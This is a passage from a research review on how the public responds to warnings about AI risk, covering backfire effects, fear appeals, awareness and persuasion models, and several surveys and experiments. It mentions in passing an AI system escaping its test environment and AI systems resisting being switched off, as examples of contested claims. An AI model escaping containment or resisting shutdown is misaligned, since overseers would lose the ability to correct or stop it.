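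Corrections didn't always work, however. *The backfire effect is elusive* (Mind Hacks, 2018) reports that they significantly improved beliefs on 85% of the issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. Conservatives showed no clear movement on about one issue in six. This gives some support to the view that warnings fail to persuade a hostile audience, but not to the view that they harden it.

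Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, offer a reason why backfire appears in some studies but not others. They asked people to rate 21 false claims from 0 to 10, such as that the British spread Marmite is mainly made of meat. Some people then read a correction of each claim, and everyone rated the claims again three weeks later. The first experiment had 388 participants and the second had 532.

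In the first experiment, an average of 13% of people who read a correction raised their belief in the claim by two points or more, compared with 24% of people who read no correction. Without that comparison, the 13% would look like a backfire in one person out of eight. In both experiments, people who read a correction were not significantly more likely to raise their belief in any of the claims than people who read none. Only the second experiment assigned people at random.

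Some claims appeared to backfire far more often than others. The best predictor was reliability, measured by how consistently people who received no correction answered the same question twice. Less reliable claims appeared to backfire more, with correlations of −0.61 and −0.73 in the two experiments. Claims that people considered important or had believed strongly were no more likely to backfire, contrary to the usual theory. In an earlier review, three of the same researchers had found that 81% of reported backfires came from studies that measured belief with a single question.

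Unstable answers can look like hardening. Suppose a person's answer on a scale of worry varies by chance around their underlying worry, with a standard deviation of 1 point. If researchers ask twice without giving a warning in between, about 24% of people will drop by more than a point. If a warning raises everyone's underlying worry by 0.4 points, about 16% will still drop by more than a point. A reporter could cite any of those people as evidence that the warning backfired, even though it made all of them more worried.

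Swire-Thompson and colleagues note that people who don't know where they stand can give unreliable answers. Answers about AI are likely to vary in this way because many Americans have only recently started to think about it. Committed dismissers have settled views, but the study recruited ordinary online participants rather than committed believers, so it can't rule out backfire in a small, determined group.

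Nyhan has changed his mind about how common backfire is. In *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (Nyhan, 2021), he calls it extremely rare in practice and complains that journalists and other researchers exaggerated his findings, which showed backfire in only two of five studies. He thinks false beliefs last mainly because corrections seldom reach the people who hold them, and because the effects of corrections fade or are outweighed by repeated messages from leaders. For example, more Americans accepted that Barack Obama was born in the United States after he released his birth certificate in April 2011, but by 2012 the share who accepted it had returned to its earlier level.

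Nyhan also describes how people can accept a fact without changing their opinion. They may blame someone else for it or distrust whoever reported it. A person who dismisses AI risk could come to believe that an AI system had escaped its test environment, but blame careless engineers and stay calm about AI in general. People around them might see only that their opinion hadn't changed and conclude that the evidence had no effect.

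Most of these experiments corrected false claims about the present or past, whereas AI warnings are often disputed predictions. A dismissive person can reject a forecast more easily than an official figure. That makes them more likely to keep their view, but it doesn't give them a reason to become less worried. Guess and Coppock's experiments, which also measured policy opinions, found no clear backfire either.

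### Fear and thoughts of death

Many AI warnings are frightening, and some campaigners think the fear drives people away. The largest body of research on this concerns fear appeals, messages that describe a danger to persuade people to avoid it. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined results from 127 articles, covering 27,372 participants. On average, fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behavior in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. The appeals worked better when they also told people they could do something effective about the danger, and the researchers found no circumstances in which the appeals backfired.

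Those averages come largely from health and safety campaigns, where the reader can get vaccinated or wear a seat belt. Few people know what they could do to prevent an AI catastrophe, so warnings about one may persuade less. An average across many audiences could also hide backfire among people who had already rejected the message. Still, the burden of proof lies with anyone who claims that frightening people usually hardens them. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* tested vaccine messages specifically for backfire driven by fear, and also failed to reproduce an earlier report of it.

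Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction are a special case. The researchers draw on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death cause anxiety and that people defend themselves by clinging to their self-esteem and their existing worldview. They argue that a message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may catch people's attention, but that most people will then push the thought away and dismiss it. They add that people underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced.

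Their own examples count against the part of their argument about reminders of death. They point to public interest in news about teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, and these stories are also reminders of death. They also credit *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, with mobilizing the public. They reply that people in 1983 could relate nuclear war to Hiroshima and their own memories of the Second World War. If that's right, familiarity can overcome the fear of death, and warnings about extinction by AI may fail because it seems unreal.

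Even if terror management theory is correct, it doesn't predict which way a warning would push people. A technology enthusiast who clung to their existing view would stay enthusiastic, but someone who already distrusts technology companies could come to distrust them more. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they are inferring from research in other fields and have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms operate for AI.

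They did test which messages people prefer. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from giving every message a high rating.

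Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and messages about children also did well. Messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall. They came last or second to last in most groups but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the abstract's claim that the theme performed worst across all demographics is overstated.

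The result is useful to a campaign that has room for only one message, but it can't show backfire because every choice is relative. Consider two invented sets of effects on worry:

| Theme | If every message works | If extinction backfires |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Children | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Weapons | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Extinction | +0.2 | −0.2 |

People who chose the messages that worried them most would rank the themes identically in both columns. A negative score wouldn't show that a message failed to persuade, either. Respondents pick one "most compelling" and one "least compelling" message in each question, so the scores balance around zero, and some messages will fall below it even if all 18 persuade people.

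There was also no comparison group that saw no warnings. Each person saw 60 messages, counting repeats, and on average about ten would have been about existential risk. Nobody measured worry before and after people saw the messages, and the results don't separate people who already dismissed AI risk from everyone else.

### Eleven arguments, before and after

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) comes closer to a test, because the same people gave estimates before and after reading. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed about 570 Americans in four informal rounds. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered. They read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the likelihood again. One argument was an irrelevant control, which said only that AI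 might contribute a lot to music production.

In the first round, 21 people lowered their estimate, seven raised it and 12 kept it the same. If people who moved were equally likely to go up or down, a split this uneven would occur in only about one in 80 surveys. Many of those who moved down had called the argument fairly compelling. The counterarguments that AI Impacts had listed below each argument may explain the drop better than backfire does, because estimates rose on average in later rounds, when it removed them. In the largest round, with 500 people, 20% went up, 15% went down and 65% stayed the same, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

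The counterarguments are the most natural explanation for the drop. Someone who becomes less worried after reading a case for AI risk followed by objections may simply have been persuaded by the objections. The comparison between rounds isn't conclusive, because the first round was small and the later ones had different participants. AI Impacts could have settled the question by showing the objections to a random half of the participants in a single round.

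Noise probably explains many of the individual changes. People moved more in both directions when they answered with a slider, because it was hard to return to exactly the same number. One participant cut their estimate from 26% to zero after rating an argument 4 out of 5. The argument about music ranked third from last at raising estimates but third for compellingness, a good reason to distrust the compellingness ratings. Even the upward result in the large round is uncertain, because with about 100 people moving up and 75 moving down, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time.

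The argument from expert opinion did worst. Participants read that experts give substantial credence to human extinction, with 5% as an example. A reader of the post suggested that people had moved toward that number. Before participants read anything, the average estimate across the survey was 24% and the median was 11%, so most people would have had to lower their estimates to get closer to 5%. Under the weighted-average rule from the Bayesian account, someone at 24% who gives the experts' figure a weight of one tenth moves down by 1.9 points, while someone at 1% moves up by 0.4. The average estimate would fall even though the most dismissive people became more worried instead of hardening against the warning.

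The published summary doesn't separate people who began with low estimates from the rest, so it can't show how dismissive people responded. A later survey, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), reported results for self-described experts who attended a talk and debate at Harvard on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Afterwards, 20% of them had lowered their estimate of the risk and none had raised it. But experts aren't necessarily dismissive. The median estimate among all 89 respondents was 70% after the event, so some of the experts who lowered theirs may have begun very worried. The debate also presented both sides, and the survey had no comparison group.

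### What backfire among the dismissive would look like

To find backfire, researchers would have to identify dismissive people in advance and randomly choose some of them to read a warning with no counterarguments. Backfire would mean that those who read the warning ended up less worried on average than those who didn't, with the whole confidence interval for the effect below zero. The measure should combine several questions, because single questions have often wrongly suggested backfire, and the result should be repeated in a new sample.

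The measure also needs to leave room for dismissive people to become less worried. Somebody who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% can lower it by only one percentage point, and somebody who says zero can't lower it at all. Researchers could add questions where such people can still give more extreme answers, such as how fast companies should develop AI or how much they would pay to stop new safety rules. They should report these answers separately from worry, because a person can turn against a policy without changing their mind about the danger.

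Researchers could test whether reactance is the cause by giving some participants no warning, some a mild warning, and others a forceful one with the same facts. Suppose dismissive people average 2.0 on a 7-point scale of worry with no warning and 2.2 after the mild one. If they average 1.8 after the forceful one, and are also angrier and raise more objections, reactance is a good explanation for the backfire. If they average 2.1, the forceful language has weakened the warning but hasn't reduced average worry below the no-warning level. Without the no-warning group, researchers couldn't tell whether the forceful warning had backfired or was only less effective, because it would produce less worry than the mild one in both cases.

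Hardening also implies that the change lasts. If the people at 1.8 had returned to 2.0 three weeks later, the warning would only have annoyed them for a while. If they stayed at 1.8 and then responded less than the comparison group to a second, milder warning, that would be good evidence that the first had hardened them.

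## The view that awareness decides who can be persuaded

On the awareness view, whether people can be persuaded about AI risk depends more on whether they have already heard the arguments than on their party, their values or how worried they already are. Someone who dismisses the risk might ignore a warning because they have heard it before. People new to the arguments have no reply ready, whereas dismissive engineers and worried campaigners have mostly made up their minds.

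### Receiving a message and accepting it

The political scientist Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, traces the idea to work by Philip Converse in 1962 and William McGuire in 1968. They divided persuasion into two steps. People first have to receive a message, which, as Chaiken (1980) summarizes McGuire, means paying attention to it and understanding it. Then they have to accept it. The chance that a message changes someone's mind is therefore

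P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept, if received)

Awareness makes people more likely to receive a message but can make them less likely to accept it. People who follow the news closely come across more messages, but they also know more objections to them. The last column of the invented figures below gives the chance that people change their minds when a researcher makes sure everyone receives the message.

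| Awareness | Receives | Accepts, if received | Changes in daily life | Changes in an experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

In daily life, people with moderate awareness are the most likely to change their minds. The least aware would accept the message but seldom come across it, while the most aware nearly always come across it but reject it. In an experiment, everyone is shown the message, so the effect is largest among the least aware. An experiment on AI warnings could therefore correctly identify who is open to persuasion but not whom a campaign would persuade. With these figures, it would overstate a campaign's effect on the least aware by a factor of five but estimate the effect on the most aware almost exactly.

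Outside experiments, who is most likely to be persuaded depends on how widely a message spreads. Suppose awareness *a* runs from 0 to 1, the chance of receiving a message is *a*, and the chance of accepting it once received is 1 − *a*. The chance of changing one's mind is then *a*(1 − *a*), which is highest at *a* = 0.5. If a warning is reported so widely that it reaches half of even the least aware, the chance of receiving it becomes (1 + *a*)/2. The chance of changing one's mind becomes (1 − *a*²)/2, which is highest at *a* = 0. A very widely reported story about AI should therefore persuade the least aware most, as an experiment would, while an argument that circulates only in specialist podcasts will hardly reach them.

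### Why the well informed might resist

*Information, Values, and Opinion* (Zaller, 1991) applied the two steps to people who hear two opposing messages at once. Zaller then developed the steps into the Receive-Accept-Sample model, which he set out in a 1992 book. His main addition, according to *The RAS Model* (Dobrzynska and Blais, 2005), concerns acceptance. People tend to accept messages that fit their values and reject those that don't, but only those who know enough about politics can reliably tell which is which.

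The 0.1 in the table therefore applies to aware people whose values conflict with the message. If their values agreed with it, they might accept it 80% of the time, as the least aware do. The chance of change in daily life would then rise with awareness, from 0.16 to 0.48 to 0.72. The model predicts that aware people will divide on a subject where values clash, much as cultural cognition predicts for people who know a lot of science.

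It is unclear whether AI is such a subject. Eom and colleagues found almost no party difference over AI's risk to society, so many Americans may have no political values that would lead them to accept or reject a warning. Dobrzynska and Blais point out that, in the model, awareness doesn't make such people more resistant. Those who are aware should accept messages from both sides and end up ambivalent. The usual summary of the model, that informed people are hard to persuade, leaves out the condition that their political values must bear on the subject.

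The "sample" step is another reason informed people could still move less. In Zaller's model, people answer a survey question by averaging the considerations that come to mind. If someone has heard one alarming and one reassuring argument about AI, a second alarming argument raises the alarming share from 50% to 67%. If someone has heard ten of each, one more alarming argument raises it only to 52%. The first person moves seven times as far, even though both accept the new argument completely.

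Considerations also come to mind more easily when someone has thought about them recently, according to the course handout *John Zaller's RAS Model*. Questioning people straight after a warning therefore measures its influence at its strongest, in both informed and uninformed people.

### A test in a Canadian election

Dobrzynska and Blais tested the model on the 1988 Canadian election, which parties fought over a proposed free trade agreement with the United States. The Conservatives supported the agreement, and the Liberals and New Democrats opposed it. Interviewers questioned about 80 voters on each of the campaign's 47 days, for a total of 3,609. Free trade resembled AI in that people argued about it intensely but few understood the details.

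The results fit the reception step fairly well. Dobrzynska and Blais counted people as having received the parties' messages if they knew which parties wanted closer ties with the United States. About 65% of the most aware third knew this, compared with 30% of the least aware third. The model also implies that more aware people should have learned faster, but the gap didn't grow during the campaign.

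The acceptance step fit the data poorly. Among people who had received the messages, party loyalty and views on the United States strongly predicted opinions on free trade, but no more strongly among more aware people than among less aware people. Dobrzynska and Blais also estimated that, among people inclined to oppose the agreement, the probability of supporting it fell over the campaign by 0.66 for the least aware and 0.55 for the most aware. The model predicts a larger change among the most aware.

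Other research is mixed. *Exposure to Information, Belief Integration, and Individual Responsiveness to Agenda Change* (1984) reports that from 1964 to 1980, Americans with more education and political interest responded more to changes in news coverage, which suggests that greater exposure outweighed any greater resistance. Zaller maintained in 2012 that the core of his model still worked, and used survey data to show that Democrats and Republicans in 2008 differed most among the best informed. But he acknowledged that such data can't show whether people copied their leaders or reasoned their own way to the same views.

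One campaign can't refute a general theory, and Dobrzynska and Blais concede that a defender could dispute how intense or familiar the free trade messages were. They count this as a weakness of the theory too, because someone can make almost any result fit it by redescribing the messages afterwards. To test the theory on AI warnings, researchers would need to state in advance how familiar they think an argument is and to whom.

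### When people have already heard the warning

When a warning doesn't change informed people's minds, they may have accepted it before the study began rather than resisted it. In *Learning More from Political Communication Experiments*, Druckman and Leeper (2012) call exposure to a message before an experiment "pretreatment" and complain that almost all experiments on political messages pay it little attention. They ran two studies of its effects and controlled the earlier exposure themselves in one of them.

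Suppose an argument raises worry by 0.8 points the first time someone hears it and has no effect after that. A researcher presents it to 100 people who have never heard it and 100 who have. The average effect is 0.4 points, and the informed half appear impossible to persuade because the argument had already raised their worry by the same 0.8 points before the study began.

Pretreatment and resistance both explain a small effect among the informed, but they differ in other ways.

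| Reason the informed barely move | Their worry before the study | Response to a new argument |
|---|---|---|
| They already accepted the warning | Higher than the uninformed | As large as anyone's |
| They resist warnings | No higher, perhaps lower | Small |
| They have many considerations in mind | Could be anywhere | Small |

These predictions are only rough. A person who has heard both the warnings and the rebuttals may be no more worried than someone who has heard neither, even though both messages worked. A better test is to show informed people an argument they can't have heard before. Engagious's uncontrolled focus groups are slight evidence for pretreatment, because the script that worked with both liberals and conservatives described an incident most participants hadn't heard of.

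Linos and Twist (2017) found in *Diverse Pre-Treatment Effects in Survey Experiments* that pretreatment by news coverage can lead researchers to overestimate a message's effect as well as underestimate it. For example, a reader who half remembers a news story about an AI system escaping its test environment might find a warning more believable because of it. Linos and Twist also found that clear information was more likely than unclear information to affect people before an experiment. If the same is true of AI, pretreatment should be more common for simple claims, such as that AI will take jobs, than for the complicated argument for why an AI system might resist being switched off.

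### An evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares provide the most direct evidence that familiarity matters for AI warnings. At their event in March 2026, Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising common objections, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people came. Before and after, attendees used their phones to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded. They chose among seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and Kestin and Soares averaged the midpoints.

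Among the 89 people whose answers could be matched, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people went up, six went down and 54 stayed in the same range. The table divides 88 of them by how much they said they had previously heard or read about the arguments.

| Prior familiarity | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
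| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing before and, judging by the totals, went up. Across all 89 people, the rank correlation between familiarity and change was −0.38. A value of −1 would mean that change always fell as familiarity rose, and 0 would mean no relation. With so few people, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.2 to −0.55.

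People who knew the arguments fairly well were less likely to change their minds than newcomers, but those who did moved at least as far. The nine newcomers who went up rose by about 20 points each. The 12 moderately familiar people who went up must have risen by about 25 points or more each, because their group averaged +10 even though three of its members went down.

The experts' fall is weak evidence because it comes from only two people, and two people who move at random will both go down a quarter of the time. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to weigh the objections, such as the idea that language models might understand human values because they learn from human writing.

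People's starting estimates did not significantly predict whose estimates would change. This may be the most useful result, because familiarity and worry are easily confused. If newcomers had changed their estimates more only because they started out less worried, low starting estimates should have predicted change too. Familiarity was also not significantly correlated with starting estimates, so the familiar and unfamiliar groups arrived with similar views and responded differently. But a correlation weaker than about 0.2 would usually go undetected in a sample of 89, and a public lecture on human extinction probably attracts few people who firmly dismiss the idea, so the result doesn't show that dismissive people would respond like everyone else.

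It also fits poorly with pretreatment. If familiar attendees had already accepted the arguments, they should have arrived more worried than the newcomers, and the newcomers should have caught up. Instead, the groups began at similar levels, and afterwards the more familiar attendees tended to give lower estimates (a rank correlation of −0.25). Self-selection could explain this. A person who knows almost nothing about AI risk but gives up an evening to hear about it may be unusually inclined to worry, whereas a well-read person might attend out of professional interest.

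The biggest problem with the familiarity result is that Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just heard several surprising arguments might decide they had known only "a little" before, while someone who heard nothing surprising might choose "a great deal". Suppose 60 people are equally familiar beforehand, and 20 of them change their minds. If half of those 20 and a tenth of the other 40 call themselves newcomers, 71% of the self-described newcomers will have changed their minds, compared with 22% of everyone else. That contrast is steeper than the real one, even though familiarity has no effect in this example.

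Random changes in answers are unlikely to produce 29 rises and only six falls, so something about the evening probably raised estimates. There was no comparison group, so the cause could have been the arguments or social pressure after an hour with a persuasive speaker. Anonymous answers reduce that pressure but don't remove it, and newcomers may feel it most. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If unimpressed listeners were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the average change would be too high.

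Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the study and the book that the event promoted. He leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. He and Kestin did report the experts' fall and most of these limitations. But he isn't a neutral judge of his own talk, and people with no stake in the result need to repeat the study, preferably assigning listeners at random.

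### Personal stories about unfamiliar risks

Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, avoid several of these problems. They asked about familiarity beforehand and assigned people at random. Before collecting the data, they also preregistered the prediction that effects would be larger among the less familiar. However, neither of their two experiments is about the risks of AI. One is about cuts to American science funding and the other is about cyberattacks on satellites, and AI is only the tool that delivers the message.

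The As-If Machine is a system of language models that helps people write a story about their own lives in an imagined future. A participant first describes their circumstances. The system writes an opening, and the participant continues the story for six or seven minutes, accepting or ignoring suggestions as they type. In the story for the science funding experiment (1,007 people), the participant has to wait 14 months to see a medical specialist because training grants were cut. In the story for the satellite experiment (894 people), an attack disrupts services such as card payments and navigation.

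Other participants read a ready-made story on the same subject or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. Ashkinaze and colleagues then measured how close the risk felt to people's own lives and what policies they supported. The table gives the As-If Machine's effects in standard deviations. "Less familiar" means people rated their familiarity with the subject at 1 or 2 out of 7.

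| Outcome | Compared with | Less familiar | More familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding: closeness | Ready-made story | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| | Unrelated writing | 1.09 | 0.52 |
| Science funding: policy views | Ready-made story | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| | Unrelated writing | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Satellites: closeness | Ready-made story | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| | Unrelated writing | 1.22 | 0.62 |
| Satellites: policy views | Ready-made story | 0.68 | 0.47 |
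| | Unrelated writing | 0.84 | 0.53 |

The effect is larger among the less familiar in all eight rows, as the researchers predicted. The eight results aren't independent, because each experiment uses the same As-If Machine group for both comparisons. In the satellite experiment, the difference in effect between less and more familiar participants was statistically significant only in the comparisons with unrelated writing.

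The comparisons with no message are the relevant ones for the awareness view, because they show the effect of getting a message about a risk at all. The comparisons with a ready-made story show only whether one kind of message beats another. If readers unfamiliar with a risk learn a lot from both kinds, the difference between them could be small even though familiarity matters a great deal. In the comparisons with no message, the prediction held up well for how close a risk feels but less well for policy views. When Ashkinaze and colleagues treated familiarity as a continuous scale and corrected for the number of traits they examined, familiarity predicted the effect on closeness in both experiments but not the effect on policy views in either.

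Views on well-known subjects also moved less than views on obscure ones. Compared with unrelated writing, the As-If Machine changed views on satellite security by 0.67 standard deviations and views on science funding by only 0.10, which could be due to chance. Over two years, national news outlets ran 493 stories that mentioned science funding and 17 that mentioned satellite or space cybersecurity. Participants in the science funding experiment were about twice as likely to mention in their comments that they already held a view or knew about the issue (13.7% against 6.5%). The experiments used different questions and slightly different versions of the system, so the contrast doesn't prove familiarity was the cause.

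If awareness decides who can be persuaded, the public's response to AI warnings may depend on how specific the warning is. AI is often in the news, so the general topic is familiar, more like science funding, but particular dangers may be as unfamiliar as satellite attacks.

### AI experts who don't know the safety arguments

The awareness view is that newcomers change their minds the most, which leaves open whether well-informed people end up worried. Field (2025) reports in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that the least informed AI experts are the least worried. He surveyed 111 people with professional experience or graduate training in AI, about 10% of those he emailed, and asked how well they knew several ideas from AI safety research.

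Many of the experts didn't know these ideas. For example, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. This is the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Experts who knew the idea better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, although the correlation was only −0.23. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than people, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of the rest.

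Field suggests that experts may be skeptical more because they are unfamiliar with the ideas about AI risk than because they disagree with them. If he is right, many skeptical experts are unconcerned rather than dismissive, and explaining the ideas would make them more worried. But their skepticism could easily be the cause of their unfamiliarity. An expert who thinks of AI as an ordinary tool has less reason to read about machines that resist being switched off than one who fears disaster.

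A handful of people could also account for much of the pattern. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, and most of them came from the fellowship program that supported the survey. They averaged 1.57 on a 5-point scale of agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks, and everyone else averaged about 3.3. Assuming they also knew instrumental convergence better than the others by two standard deviations, these two differences alone would produce a correlation of about −0.24, even if knowledge and worry were unrelated among the other hundred experts.

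Field also tested whether reading about the risks affects experts' concern. He randomly gave each expert one of four texts: a summary of the dangers by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly overall, but no text had a clear effect.

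Field takes this as a sign that experts hold firm worldviews, which fits the idea that people who have thought about a subject are hard to persuade. His sample was too small to support that conclusion. Only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, or about 22 per text. With groups that small, a comparison of two groups' final answers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about one point on a 5-point scale, and a short text usually has a far smaller effect. He also compared the four texts with one another, but did not compare experts who knew the safety ideas with experts who didn't. If unfamiliarity explains their skepticism, the experts who had never heard of instrumental convergence should have changed their views most after reading Russell.

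## Whether optimists and pessimists about AI move closer together

The five accounts disagree most clearly about people whose existing opinion a message contradicts, such as an AI optimist who reads a warning or a pessimist who reads a reassurance. Each makes its own prediction about them:

- Parallel persuasion: they move toward the message about as far as everyone else does.
- Partisan motivated reasoning: they resist the message if it goes against their party, so the two sides move apart.
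- Cultural cognition: they resist it if it conflicts with their group's values, most of all if they know a lot of science.
- Hardening: they move away from it if they had already considered and dismissed its arguments.
- Awareness: they move a lot if the arguments are new to them and little if not, whichever side they started on.

For optimists and pessimists to converge, people would have to move further when a message contradicts them than when it agrees with them. None of the five accounts requires this, but the Bayesian weighted-average rule predicts it, because under that rule people move more when their views start further from the message.

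### A politician's statement about AI and jobs

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Participants first wrote a short answer about how AI and automation were affecting jobs. Most then read one of three statements by a fictitious politician, and the rest read nothing. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted new jobs and higher productivity, and promised to promote AI. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and more wealth for "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement combined the two. No statement mentioned a party, so the experiment doesn't test party cues.

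Afterwards everyone said whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, gave two reasons, and chose whether to support one of three petitions on Change.org. The table shows the effects in percentage points, compared with people who read nothing, of whom 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign a petition.

| Outcome | Optimistic statement | Balanced statement | Pessimistic statement |
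|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses as a reason | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign any petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | +0.8 |
| Chooses optimistic petition | −1.3 | −3.4 | −0.9 |
| Chooses balanced petition | +0.6 | +1.3 | +0.8 |
| Chooses pessimistic petition | −2.3 | −1.4 | +0.9 |

The pessimistic statement changed what people wanted from politicians but had no clear effect on whether they would sign petitions. The other two statements made people less willing to sign any petition.

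Some of these effects may depend on who finished the survey. Readers of a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue, and many gave up. The study's registry entry, *Beliefs and attitudes on automation and AI* (2024), lists a target of 2,900 people per group, but the final sample had 3,304 people who read nothing and only 2,650 who read the pessimistic statement. Younger, poorer and less educated people were more likely to quit, and those who quit were probably less interested too. Battiston and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on age, education and similar traits, and found slightly stronger effects, but this can't correct for a difference in interest. Comparing the pessimistic group with the optimistic group is safer, since both had to pass the questions. These groups differed by 9.3 points on intervention and 15 points on job losses, so the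 content of the statements mattered.

The effects may not have lasted. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found no differences between the groups. With about 750 people in each group, they would very probably have detected a 9.3-point difference between the optimistic and pessimistic groups if all of it had persisted. But they could easily have missed a third of that difference, which is about the share of the effect that Coppock found remaining after ten days.

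### How the effects differed by prior opinion

Battiston and colleagues used OpenAI's language model gpt-4o-mini to classify participants' prior opinions from the answers they wrote before seeing any statement. The model classified 37% of the answers as pessimistic, 23% as balanced and 11% as optimistic. The other 29% expressed no clear view.

The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention and concern about job losses only among pessimists. The pessimistic and balanced statements increased concern about job losses most among optimists. In each case, the people whose view the statement contradicted moved furthest toward it. Battiston and colleagues conclude that such statements weaken people's prior beliefs instead of reinforcing them.

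If only pessimists responded to the optimistic statement, their demand for intervention must have fallen by about 7 points to produce the average change of −2.6 points. Battiston and colleagues also say that optimists accounted for most of the pessimistic statement's effect on concern about job losses, but this is probably not literally true. Optimists were only a ninth of the sample, so to produce even half of the 12.1-point average increase, the share of them mentioning job losses would have had to rise by 54 points. More plausibly, optimists responded most strongly, but everyone else responded too.

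The researchers had predicted the opposite in their *Analysis Plan for “Beliefs and Attitudes on Automation and AI”*. They expected the statements to increase polarization, because confirmation bias would make people respond most to statements they already agreed with. Since the result contradicts their main prediction, they are unlikely to have searched the data until they found it. But the plan did not specify how they would classify the written answers, which gave them some freedom in defining the groups.

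Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, gave people in the United States and Germany scientific information about the likely effects of automation on jobs. Most participants saw automation as a major threat to employment. The information reduced this concern on average, but its effect depended on what people already believed about the future of work.

### Whether prior beliefs really weakened

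A simpler explanation for the pattern is that pessimists were already going to mention job losses. A warning can persuade only people who wouldn't otherwise have mentioned them, and a reassurance can dissuade only people who would have. Suppose that 10% of optimists and 40% of pessimists mention job losses when they read nothing. Suppose also that the pessimistic statement persuades a fifth of everyone who wouldn't have mentioned them, and that the optimistic statement dissuades a tenth of everyone who would have.

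| What people read | Optimists who mention job losses | Pessimists who mention job losses | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| Pessimistic statement | 28% | 52% | 24 points |
| Optimistic statement | 9% | 36% | 27 points |

Optimists move most after the pessimistic statement (18 points against 12), and pessimists move most after the optimistic one (4 points against 1). The example reproduces the pattern that Battiston and colleagues found, even though each statement in it is equally persuasive to both groups.

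This explanation works less well for demand for intervention. Most participants wanted politicians to intervene, so plenty of optimists could probably have changed their minds after the optimistic statement. But we can't conclude that they didn't, because only about 310 optimists read that statement and about 370 read nothing, which leaves a margin of error of roughly 7 points either way. Their demand could have fallen as much as the pessimists' did without producing a significant result.

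Another doubt concerns how gpt-4o-mini classified people's prior opinions. A research assistant found the model 89% accurate, but that was for descriptions of people's jobs, not their opinions about AI. Random mistakes wouldn't create false convergence, however, because they make the measured difference between the groups smaller than the real one. If the true effects were 18 points among optimists and 12 among pessimists, and a fifth of each group really belonged in the other, the measured effects would be 16.8 and 13.2.

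The more serious problem is that Battiston and colleagues instructed the model to treat predictions of job losses as pessimistic. A "pessimist" was therefore often someone who had brought up job losses a few minutes earlier, and the outcome measured whether the same person brought them up again. Participants had also predicted by what percentage AI would increase or reduce the number of jobs within five years. The researchers could check their result by splitting people by that number, which would require no language model. The survey asked for this prediction only before the statements, so the answers can't show whether beliefs changed afterwards. Someone can want more protection for workers, or think of job losses as a reason for it, without expecting AI to destroy more jobs than they previously expected.

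The experiment is therefore good evidence that people don't generally reject statements that contradict their views. This counts against the hardening view and against a general tendency to accept only welcome messages, at least for short statements about jobs that aren't linked to a political party. The experiment is weaker evidence for convergence, because statements that persuade both sides equally could produce the same results.

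### Petitions and polarization

Battiston and colleagues also argue that the statements reduced polarization over the petitions, which they measure as

polarization = 4 × share choosing optimistic petition × share choosing pessimistic petition

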